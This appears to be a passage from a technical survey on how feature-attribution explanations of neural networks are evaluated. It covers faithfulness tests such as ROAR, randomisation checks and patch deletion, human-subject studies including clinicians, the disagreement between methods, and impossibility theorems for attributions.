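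*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar split on small images. With Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy held until 70% of the pixels were removed, while Grad-CAM did much better. The paper suggests that smooth maps may have had an advantage. Smoothing another method's map improved its result to about Grad-CAM's level.

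The suspicion was right. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which they updated in 2026, blurred the maps of several methods and ran ROAR again. Blurring improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also did so in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a later test designed to reduce ROAR's biases. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. In the notation of information theory, with A for the original map, Ã for the blurred one, X for the image and Z for the network and explanation method:

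I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Each side measures how much a map reveals about Z once the image is known.

The shape of the removed area explains much of the bias. On photographs of 200 bird species, Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random, either as scattered pixels or as one rectangle. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy with scattered pixels missing but only 28% with a rectangle missing, because a network can guess isolated pixels from their neighbours but can't recover a bird that has been removed. ROAR therefore gives better scores to maps that highlight broad patches. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that the two methods that scored best in their tests tended to remove whole objects.

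Song and colleagues also prove that a map can do well on ROAR without containing any information about the network. In their proof, the correct answer is the first of two coin flips. Suppose a badly trained network relies on the second coin. A faithful map highlights that coin, but deleting it leaves the first, so a retrained network still gets every answer right. A rule that highlights the first coin, whatever the network does, gets a perfect result. So ROAR measures whether a map highlights pixels that are useful for the task, which may not be the pixels the network uses.

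The outline of the removed pixels can also raise or lower a map's score after retraining. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, the hole is shaped like a bird, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the hole. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, give this leak as one reason to avoid masks that depend on the image. Hooker and colleagues themselves warn that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is removed.

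### Randomising the network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used a less demanding test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, and compared each new map with the original.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should, but guided backpropagation hardly changed, even with every layer randomised. Sixt and colleagues later found the same fault in several propagation rules, including z⁺.

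Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps for a photograph of a junco still showed the bird's outline after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized. The correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost immediately when the signs of the map values were included, but stayed higher when they were ignored. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input, which doesn't depend on the weights.

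In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. A network can memorise such labels, but it learns nothing that helps with new pictures. Gradients and Grad-CAM again gave very different maps for this network and one trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence. Integrated Gradients maps changed, mainly in their signs, but they still looked like digits, so someone inspecting them could have mistaken them for real explanations.

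These results depend partly on the pictures, since a photograph with a single object may leave a map little else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images that contained two objects and trained networks to classify only one of them. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test: it highlighted the object that determined the answer, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Plain gradients also passed, so the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

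*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT and methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond when the weights are randomised. But it suggests that random weights also make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients, so part of the change in a map may be noise.

Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. A program that used the weights to generate random speckle would pass, since new weights would give new speckle. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to HiT, an image transformer designed to be interpretable, and finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. It concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and such maps can still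 highlight the wrong regions.

### Dead salmon and statistical controls

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Some of the thousands of measurements had matched by chance, and the analysis did not correct for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem and needs similar controls.

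The control it proposes is a set of networks with the same architecture but random weights. One applies the whole method to the real network and to B random ones, and measures each time how well the explanation fits. For an attribution, this could be its correlation with the measured effects of changing the input. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

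If the trained network scores better than all 20 random networks, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. This test is stricter than that of Adebayo and colleagues, which only requires the maps to differ. Here, the explanation has to fit the trained network better than explanations of random networks fit theirs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes of language models' internal values. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews well above chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the task was to predict parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. A random network still preserves much of the information in its input words, so a probe can detect a word like "awful" even when the network is untrained. The probes' accuracy is therefore poor evidence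 that BERT computes sentiment, though the result doesn't show that BERT lacks information about it.

In another case, trained layers clearly outperformed random ones. Probes on Pythia-160M, a small language model, estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's input vectors already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

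Statistical controls cannot help when several explanations fit equally well. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. One explanation keeps only A, another keeps only B, and a third keeps both. If a test switches off the units that an explanation leaves out and compares the outputs, all three score perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation still leaves a tie between A and B. Setting one unit to 1 while the input is 0 separates the three explanations. The network outputs 1 whichever unit is set, and only the explanation with both units predicts this in both cases. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments will be needed, so the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

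### Artificial birds with removable parts

Synthetic data lets researchers control what an image contains. *FunnyBirds* (2023), an earlier benchmark by Hesse and colleagues, has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and a program can draw the same bird without any one of them. A bird with a missing part never matches another species. Researchers can therefore remove the tail without leaving a grey square or a hole, and compare the change in the model's score with the attribution given to the tail.

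Knowing how someone built the images doesn't reveal how a network classifies them. A species might have a unique beak and a unique tail, and a network could learn to use only the beak. A map that highlights both would match the design of the images but misdescribe the network. Removing each part and running the network again avoids this mistake by testing which parts affect the output.

However, cartoon birds are much simpler than photographs. When Hesse and colleagues ran 19 attribution methods on *FunnyBirds*, all scored between 0.48 and 0.59, so the benchmark barely separates them. Its results also don't reliably hold for photographs. On the cartoon birds, Integrated Gradients did better with a black baseline than with uniform random noise, but on photographs it did worse with the black baseline.

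### Removing one patch from real photographs

For real photographs, Hesse and colleagues divide each image into 16 patches and delete one patch at a time. The drop in the logit is the measured importance of that patch. They add up the attributions inside each patch and compare the two rankings:

score = average over images of r(attribution sums, logit drops)

Here r is the rank correlation, and the result is called the in-domain single-deletion score. Doubling all of a network's logits would double the drops without changing their order, so the score, unlike an ordinary deletion curve, can be used to compare different networks fairly.

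Each network is first fine-tuned for 30 rounds on the training images so that missing patches become familiar. Half of these images are intact, and the other half have one random patch set to zero. Because the patch is chosen at random, its position gives no clue to the image's class. The same fine-tuned network is used to test every attribution method, whereas ROAR trains new networks for each one. For ResNet-50, fine-tuning took about seven hours and raised accuracy from 42% to 54% on images with the most damaging patch removed.

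Fine-tuning changes the network only slightly. The probability the fine-tuned network gave to the correct answer differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Rankings of methods with zeros correlated at 0.99 with those from random noise and 0.96 with those from blur, so this test largely avoids the problem that *Back to the Baseline* found.

Hesse and colleagues evaluated 23 methods, including the built-in explanations of B-cos and BagNet. The table compares some of their ResNet-50 results with results from three other tests. Higher is better in every column, but the scales differ.

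| Method | Patch test, fine-tuned network | Patch test, original network | Deletion in many steps | *FunnyBirds* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random-noise baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.562 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 | 0.555 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 | 0.587 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 | 0.576 |
| Plain gradient (absolute values) | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.196 | 0.517 |
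| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.075 | 0.168 | 0.395 | 0.519 |
| Gradient times input | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 0.545 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.224 | 0.479 |

Among methods that work on any differentiable network, Integrated Gradients with a random-noise baseline did best, but it reached only about 0.25, so its ranking of the 16 patches was only loosely related to their measured effects. Grad-CAM did best on both tests that use unfamiliar images, and a version of Integrated Gradients did best on both that use familiar ones. SmoothGrad-Squared did well on ROAR but came near the bottom of the fine-tuned patch test. This fits the finding that broad patches score well on ROAR.

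Tests also give conflicting results on whether maps should keep signs, which show whether evidence is for or against an answer. Earlier work had found that maps do better without them. In the patch test, however, taking absolute values cut the best method's score from 0.255 to 0.125. Hesse and colleagues traced the conflict to the usual practice of computing a map once and then deleting nearly the whole image. When they recomputed the map after each deletion, signed maps also scored best in deletion tests.

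### Does the patch test favour BagNet?

The networks with built-in explanations scored higher than every method applied to ResNet-50:

| Network | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 76.9% | 0.255 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 75.8% | 0.314 |
| BagNet-33 | 64.2% | 68.4% | 0.797 |

BagNet has an advantage in this test because it scores patches of 33 by 33 pixels separately and averages the results. The test deletes squares of 56 by 56 pixels from a picture 224 pixels wide. Deleting a square changes only the scores of the patches that overlap it, and BagNet's map consists of those same scores. The measured drop is therefore close to the sum of the attributions in the square. The two differ only because some patches straddle the square's edge and because a blank area may itself count for or against an answer.

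BagNet's high score is justified, since its map does predict what happens when a patch disappears. But the score mostly confirms a property that Brendel and Bethge built into the network, and it doesn't measure which pixels matter inside a patch. B-cos lets distant parts of an image interact, so it doesn't have this advantage. Its lead of 0.06 over the best method on ResNet-50 is smaller but is better evidence of whether training for interpretability helps.

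The standard is also debatable. The test defines importance as the effect of removing one patch, so leave-one-out with the same 16 patches would get a perfect score by definition, using 17 queries. Like leave-one-out, the test therefore misses redundant evidence. If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for the answer "dog", a map that credits both would lose points. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test ignores combinations of patches, but argue that any explanation simpler than the network has to approximate something.

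### Are more accurate networks harder to explain?

Because the score can be compared across networks, Hesse and colleagues could change one part of a network's design at a time and see whether most attribution methods did better or worse.

Scores fell steadily as depth increased from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, while accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 70.6% to 78.8%. Widening ResNet-50 also raised accuracy and lowered scores for almost all methods. Relative to the accuracy gained, though, added width lowered patch-test scores less than added depth did. VGG-16 had higher scores than ResNet-50, while ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, had lower scores but was the most accurate network tested, at 82.7%.

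Every method tested scored higher on ResNet-50 without batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training. Removing the remaining bias terms as well raised the scores of almost all methods again. The network's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 75.1% without batch normalisation and to 73.3% without either. Explaining the logit instead of the probability also raised almost every score, without changing the network or its accuracy.

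More accurate networks tended to have lower best scores. Hesse and colleagues present this as the first large-scale confirmation of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The size of the trade-off varies greatly. B-cos is about 1 percentage point less accurate than ResNet-50 after fine-tuning, while BagNet is 8.5 points less accurate.

The trade-off may come partly from the form of the explanation. A heatmap gives each patch one number, so it cannot represent interactions between patches, which Brendel and Bethge found to be stronger in more accurate networks. The experiment shows that more accurate image classifiers are harder to explain with heatmaps, but it does not show whether the trade-off would be as large for explanations that include combinations of patches.

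### Training an explainer to pass the tests

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, collect ten measures of faithfulness and note that such measures often contradict each other. Four of the ten compare the size of the attributions with changes in the output, and the other six, including deletion and insertion, use only the order of the features. Guo and colleagues train a separate neural network to produce explanations that do well on all ten.

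They first explain each training example with several existing methods, discard near-duplicates and keep only the explanations that pass a threshold on every measure. The new network learns to imitate these explanations. It also gets a reward when the summed attributions of a group of features correlate with the change in output when that group is removed. Across 12 tasks with images, text and tables, including the sentiment of film reviews, the network had the highest overall score on the ten measures.

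Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation is optimal on all ten measures if it has the best possible correlation for every choice of groups. This condition is demanding even for the small network. At (2, 1), removing x1 alone lowers the output by 2 and removing x2 alone lowers it by 1, so a perfect fit requires x1's attribution to be twice x2's. But removing both inputs also lowers the output by 2, so if the groups are x2 alone and both inputs together, a perfect fit requires equal attributions. No explanation fits both choices of groups perfectly, because the inputs interact. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that a best explanation exists for networks with interactions.

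High scores are also less informative when the explainer was trained to do well on the same measures, since it may learn their biases along with whatever they measure correctly. Once trained, it produces an explanation from the input alone, without using the model it explains. This makes it fast, but replacing all of that model's weights with random numbers would not change the explanations until someone retrained the explainer.

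## Do explanations help the people who use them?

The tests in the previous section compare an explanation with the network without involving people, so an explanation can pass them and still be useless. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) describe two extremes in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. A complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict how the network will classify a photograph. A simple rule is easy to follow but misleads if it leaves out too much of what the network does.

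### How complicated is a heatmap?

Samek and colleagues saved heatmaps as JPEG files and used file size as a rough measure of how hard each map is to read. JPEG needs more bytes to store fine detail than smooth areas. The table gives average sizes in bytes.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 698 | 694 |
| LRP | 1,828 | 2,928 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5,795 | 5,978 |

Measured by file size, occlusion maps are the easiest to read. In the Integrated Gradients maps, every pixel carries information, which Samek and colleagues call overwhelming. The ranking depends partly on the settings. The occlusion maps were made with squares 32 pixels wide, and smaller squares would give more detailed maps and larger files. File size also doesn't measure what a map shows. A blank map would have the smallest file, and a bright patch takes up about the same space whether it lies on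 the dog or on the lawn.

### Predicting what a network will do

Colin and colleagues measured understanding by asking people to predict a network's answers. Participants studied five photographs with the network's answers, and most groups also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new photographs without heatmaps, so they could not infer the answers from the heatmaps. Each person did three rounds. The study recruited 1,150 people online, and about 240 for each of three tasks passed the screening.

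In the first task, the network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts cannot tell apart by shape. In the third, it had to tell kit foxes from red foxes, and half of its answers were wrong. The table shows how accurately people who saw heatmaps predicted the network's answers, divided by the accuracy of people who saw none, so 1 means the heatmaps did not help.

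| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

People who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of the model's answers on the husky and wolf task in the last round, compared with 63% for people without maps. Only SmoothGrad gave a statistically significant benefit on both of the first two tasks, and no method helped on the fox task.

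Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. Highlighting the snow behind a husky immediately reveals the rule, but highlighting a fox's ears doesn't show what about the ears matters. Consistent with this, the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because it comes from only three tasks.

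File size and faithfulness scores predicted usefulness less well. Simpler maps were more useful on the husky task, but there was no clear pattern on the leaf task. Maps with better deletion scores were, if anything, slightly less useful. This is a reason not to choose a map by its deletion score, but it doesn't show that faithfulness is harmful, because deletion scores are a flawed measure of it.

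### Noticing when a network is wrong

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether an image classifier's label was right. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training photographs with that label. One type of heatmap came from a program that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier. A third of the photographs had tiny alterations that made the classifier mislabel them.

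| Shown in addition | Correct judgements, varied photographs | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Optimised mask | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Similar photographs helped people most on the varied pictures, but on dog breeds both similar photographs and the optimised mask made people significantly worse at the task. In a separate test with 11 AI experts, similar photographs were also more useful than Grad-CAM.

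Heatmaps appeared more helpful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and weighted easy and hard cases by how often they occur. An automatic rule that accepts a label when the classifier's confidence is high made the right choice for 80.8% of the varied photographs. People who saw the confidence reached 84.8%, and people who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.8%. However, the heatmap that ignores the classifier produced much of the same gain, so the maps may have helped mainly by drawing attention to the object. On dog breeds, the automatic rule was more accurate than people with or without heatmaps.

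In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) compared heatmaps with prototype networks, which justify a decision by the input's resemblance to training examples. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each. The table covers bird photographs and includes ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. In the first task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. In the second, they saw four predictions with explanations and picked the one they thought was correct, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

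| Explanation | Believed a correct prediction | Believed a wrong prediction | Picked the correct one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much of the misplaced confidence the explanations caused.

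The last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly. When the network was wrong, people using Grad-CAM maps picked the correct answer 26.4% of the time, which is close to chance. The maps therefore did little to help people when they most needed to overrule the network.

BagNet's results show that an exact explanation can be hard to read. BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap contains the most evidence, so people could identify its prediction by finding the reddest of four maps. They did this about half the time when BagNet was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong.

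People often disagreed with the prototype networks about which patches look alike, and their similarity ratings correlated at only 0.06 with ProtoTree's. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the networks' similarity scores and asked for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. The results also apply to simplified explanations, which Kim and colleagues used because the full versions overwhelmed people in early trials.

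Participants still valued explanations. They wanted a network without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

### Do explanations improve on the AI's advice alone?

An AI system's advice can help people even if its explanation adds nothing, so the two effects need separate tests. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of people making classification decisions. Advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help (4,589 participants), but by only 0.09 compared with advice without explanations (7,706 participants).

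Even that small gain may be an overestimate. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05, which is not distinguishable from zero, in those with a low risk. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or examples) made no significant difference. Haag excluded studies in which people predict a model's answers, so these averages don't contradict the benefits Colin and colleagues found.

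A review of heatmap studies, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), likewise found that results depended strongly on the AI's accuracy and surprisingly little on the explanation.

The gain may be small partly because explanations increase trust in wrong advice as well as right advice. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) studied an assistant that explains an AI's advice in conversation. People who trusted the system more and found its explanations more useful were less likely to reject good advice but more likely to accept bad advice, and the two effects cancelled out. People who scored better on a test of how the AI used its features made better decisions, so understanding seems to matter more than trust.

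There is less evidence on whether explanations help people who use language models. Madsen and colleagues had annotators judge whether Steerling-8B's concepts and their names made sense, which is a different and probably easier task than using those concepts to catch a wrong answer.

### Doctors reading scans

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies with 861 clinicians. Most of the studies tested heatmaps or other attributions. Thirty-three had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, often because they were small.

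Among the studies that measured each outcome directly, 24 of 33 reported more trust and 23 of 34 reported better decisions. The second figure can include improvements that came from the AI's advice rather than the explanations. In one of the 23 studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. The difference between the last two results was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the maps added to the benefit of the prediction.

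Other careful studies were also discouraging. In an emergency department, 45 physicians were shown predictions with Grad-CAM maps during their real work and did not change their diagnoses. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy.

Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes, and two found that they do. Both used systems designed to discourage automatic agreement, one by presenting contrasting explanations. In another of the six, clinicians agreed with the AI in 86% of the cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong.

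Some of the more favourable results come from weak study designs. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images, first without and then with Grad-CAM maps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. They always saw the maps on their second reading of the same images, so familiarity may explain part of both gains.

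A heatmap is most likely to help when the location it highlights is informative to an expert. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* describes a photograph of a person with Noonan syndrome, a genetic condition. Clinicians who saw a heatmap improved their answers more than those who saw only the AI's prediction. A specialist suggested the heatmap had drawn attention to the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome. This is one example, picked because the two groups differed so much on it.

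A different format may work better for other purposes. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 118 people saw explanations from LIME, LRP or a program that alters the image until the AI's answer changes. The altered images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, so doctors may respond differently.

### Finding a shortcut

Developers also use explanations to check whether a network relies on an accidental clue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this use by planting a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in training images. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't use it) to 5 (definitely use it). They warned some participants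 that the classifiers might rely on accidental clues. The table gives the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a planted clue.

| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more doubtful, but no group clearly rejected the faulty classifiers without a warning, and only the TCAV group did with one. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user chooses, so the user has to suspect the tag before testing for it.

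Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps automatically. On X-rays with a hospital tag, the maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but often also when it did not. On X-rays without the tag, they gave little sign that anything was wrong, and they never reliably revealed the blurred background. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. Its evidence is a score for comparing explanation methods, and a person may still miss a clue that such a score picks up.

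The horse watermark, which researchers found with LRP, shows that heatmaps can expose a shortcut nobody suspected, though this one was visible and common. The classifier was an older design rather than a deep network, but LRP applies to both. According to Samek and Müller, the classifier also recognised boats by the water and trains by the rails. In related work, researchers found deep networks that classified aeroplanes partly by traces of the padding around the images.

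A method called SpRAy saved the researchers from inspecting thousands of heatmaps one by one. It computes a heatmap for every image, smooths and rescales the maps, and groups similar ones. For the horse photographs, it produced four groups: the horse and rider, the watermark in upright pictures, the watermark in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. An expert then only has to judge whether each group shows a sensible way to recognise a horse.

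Heatmaps are better suited to finding shortcuts a model has learned than to judging single predictions. A developer can study many images at leisure and needs to notice a repeated pattern only once, while a doctor has to decide about one patient. But published successes are a biased sample, since developers can't report the shortcuts they failed to notice. A heatmap can also highlight a watermark that the model doesn't rely on, so the developer still has to remove the watermark from the photographs and check whether the score falls.

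## What can an explanation of a complex model guarantee?

A developer who suspects that a network relies on a watermark can edit the watermark out of a photograph and run the network again. Most people who receive an explanation can't run that kind of test. A borrower or a patient sees one decision and one explanation, and wants to conclude, for example, that a higher income would have helped. Whether that conclusion is safe depends on which question the explanation answers and on how complicated the network might be.

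### One network, several questions

The table shows the results for the small network max(0, x1 + x2 - 1) at (2, 1), where the output is 2. Methods that need a baseline use zero.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | How fast does the output change when this input changes slightly? |
| Occlusion (leave-one-out) | 2 | 1 | How far does the output fall if one removes only this input? |
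| LIME, equal weights | 1.5 | 0.5 | Which weighted sum best fits the outputs on all the masked inputs? |
| LIME, each removal cuts the weight to a quarter | 1.8 | 0.8 | Which weighted sum fits best if masks close to the original count more? |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 0.5 | How much does this input add, averaged over every order of adding the inputs? |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.33 | 0.67 | How much does this input add as all inputs move together from the baseline? |
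| LRP-0 | 2 | 1 | How much does this input add to the sum inside the neuron, where the bias adds -1? |
| LRP, z⁺ rule | 1.33 | 0.67 | What is this input's share of the output if only positive contributions count? |

Every row is a correct answer to its own question, but two rows can match by coincidence. For example, the z⁺ rule and Integrated Gradients agree here, but for max(0, x1 - x2) at (3, 1) the z⁺ rule gives (2, 0) and Integrated Gradients gives (3, -1).

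Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, which path to follow between the two, which neighbourhood counts as local, and what quantity to pass back through the layers. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

### How often do methods disagree?

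Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation tools. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements between methods. Since 24 considered values from different methods incomparable, they didn't expect the numbers to match, but they worried when methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One data scientist recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one explanation and weighed against it according to another.

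Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measurements. Two of them compare the k highest-ranked features in a pair of explanations:

feature agreement = (features that appear in both lists) / k

rank agreement = (features that hold the same position in both lists) / k

If one explanation ranks age, income and debt in that order and another ranks income, age and debt, their feature agreement is 1 but their rank agreement is 1/3.

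One study compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on four datasets. One dataset contained records from COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. For a neural network trained on these records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for several defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, the rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.

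On photographs, how closely two methods agreed depended on the size of the features. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP were also more likely to agree because both fit a linear model to masked images and differ mainly in how they weight those images.

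Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, rather than from errors. On the COMPAS records, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which measure sensitivity, agreed strongly with each other, as did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which measure contribution. Every pairing across the two groups disagreed strongly.

Users may choose between methods on other grounds. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was shown and gradient times input in 7%. They commonly cited a method's theory or recent publication, a match with their intuition, and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules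 of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fitted the model. Fourteen people are too few to show how common each approach is, but choosing the explanation that matches one's intuition is a poor way to discover unexpected model behavior.

### The impossibility theorem

People also use attributions to answer questions the methods were not designed for. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers two of them, whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output responds to the feature at all. Both concern what happens when one feature varies within a certain distance of its present value. For example, the paper cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on the trial's survival results.

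Their main theorem has four premises:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question. If an applicant asks about incomes within 5% of their own, a baseline income of zero satisfies this.
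- The model may be any member of a rich class. For each behaviour that the user wants to tell apart, the class contains models that behave that way near the input and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size form such a class.
- The user relies on the attribution alone, and the user's way of interpreting it has to work for every model in the class.

The conclusion is that no way of interpreting the attribution is sure to beat guessing. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the models that rise, and the sensitivity the lowest over all those that fall. Then

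specificity ≤ 1 - sensitivity

Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

Functions of a single feature are enough to show why. With only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the output minus the baseline output. The table uses the input x = 2 and a baseline of 0.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Effect of raising x slightly |
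|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 | Output rises |
| 3x - 4 · max(0, x - 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | Output falls |
| x + 4 · max(0, 1 - x) | 4 | 2 | -2 | Output rises |

The first two functions have the same attribution but respond to x in opposite ways. The first and third are identical whenever x is above 1, yet their attributions have opposite signs because the functions differ at the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any attribution, the class contains a model with both. The linearity premise extends the argument to many features, since a model can depend on one feature and ignore the rest.

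SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy the theorem's two requirements, and the theorem shows that satisfying them isn't enough to reveal a model's local behaviour. Later summaries sometimes misstate this result. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so that methods must disagree. The theorem also concerns the worst case over a class of models, so it doesn't prove that SHAP misleads about any particular network. If the user knows that the model is linear, the third premise fails and the attribution does reveal how the output responds.

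The errors also occur in cases that aren't contrived. Bilodeau and colleagues consider simple curves such as ax² - x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the baseline inputs average 0 and their squares average 0.75. At x = 1, the attribution is 0.25a - 1 and the slope is 2a - 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which is true of 31% of the curves.

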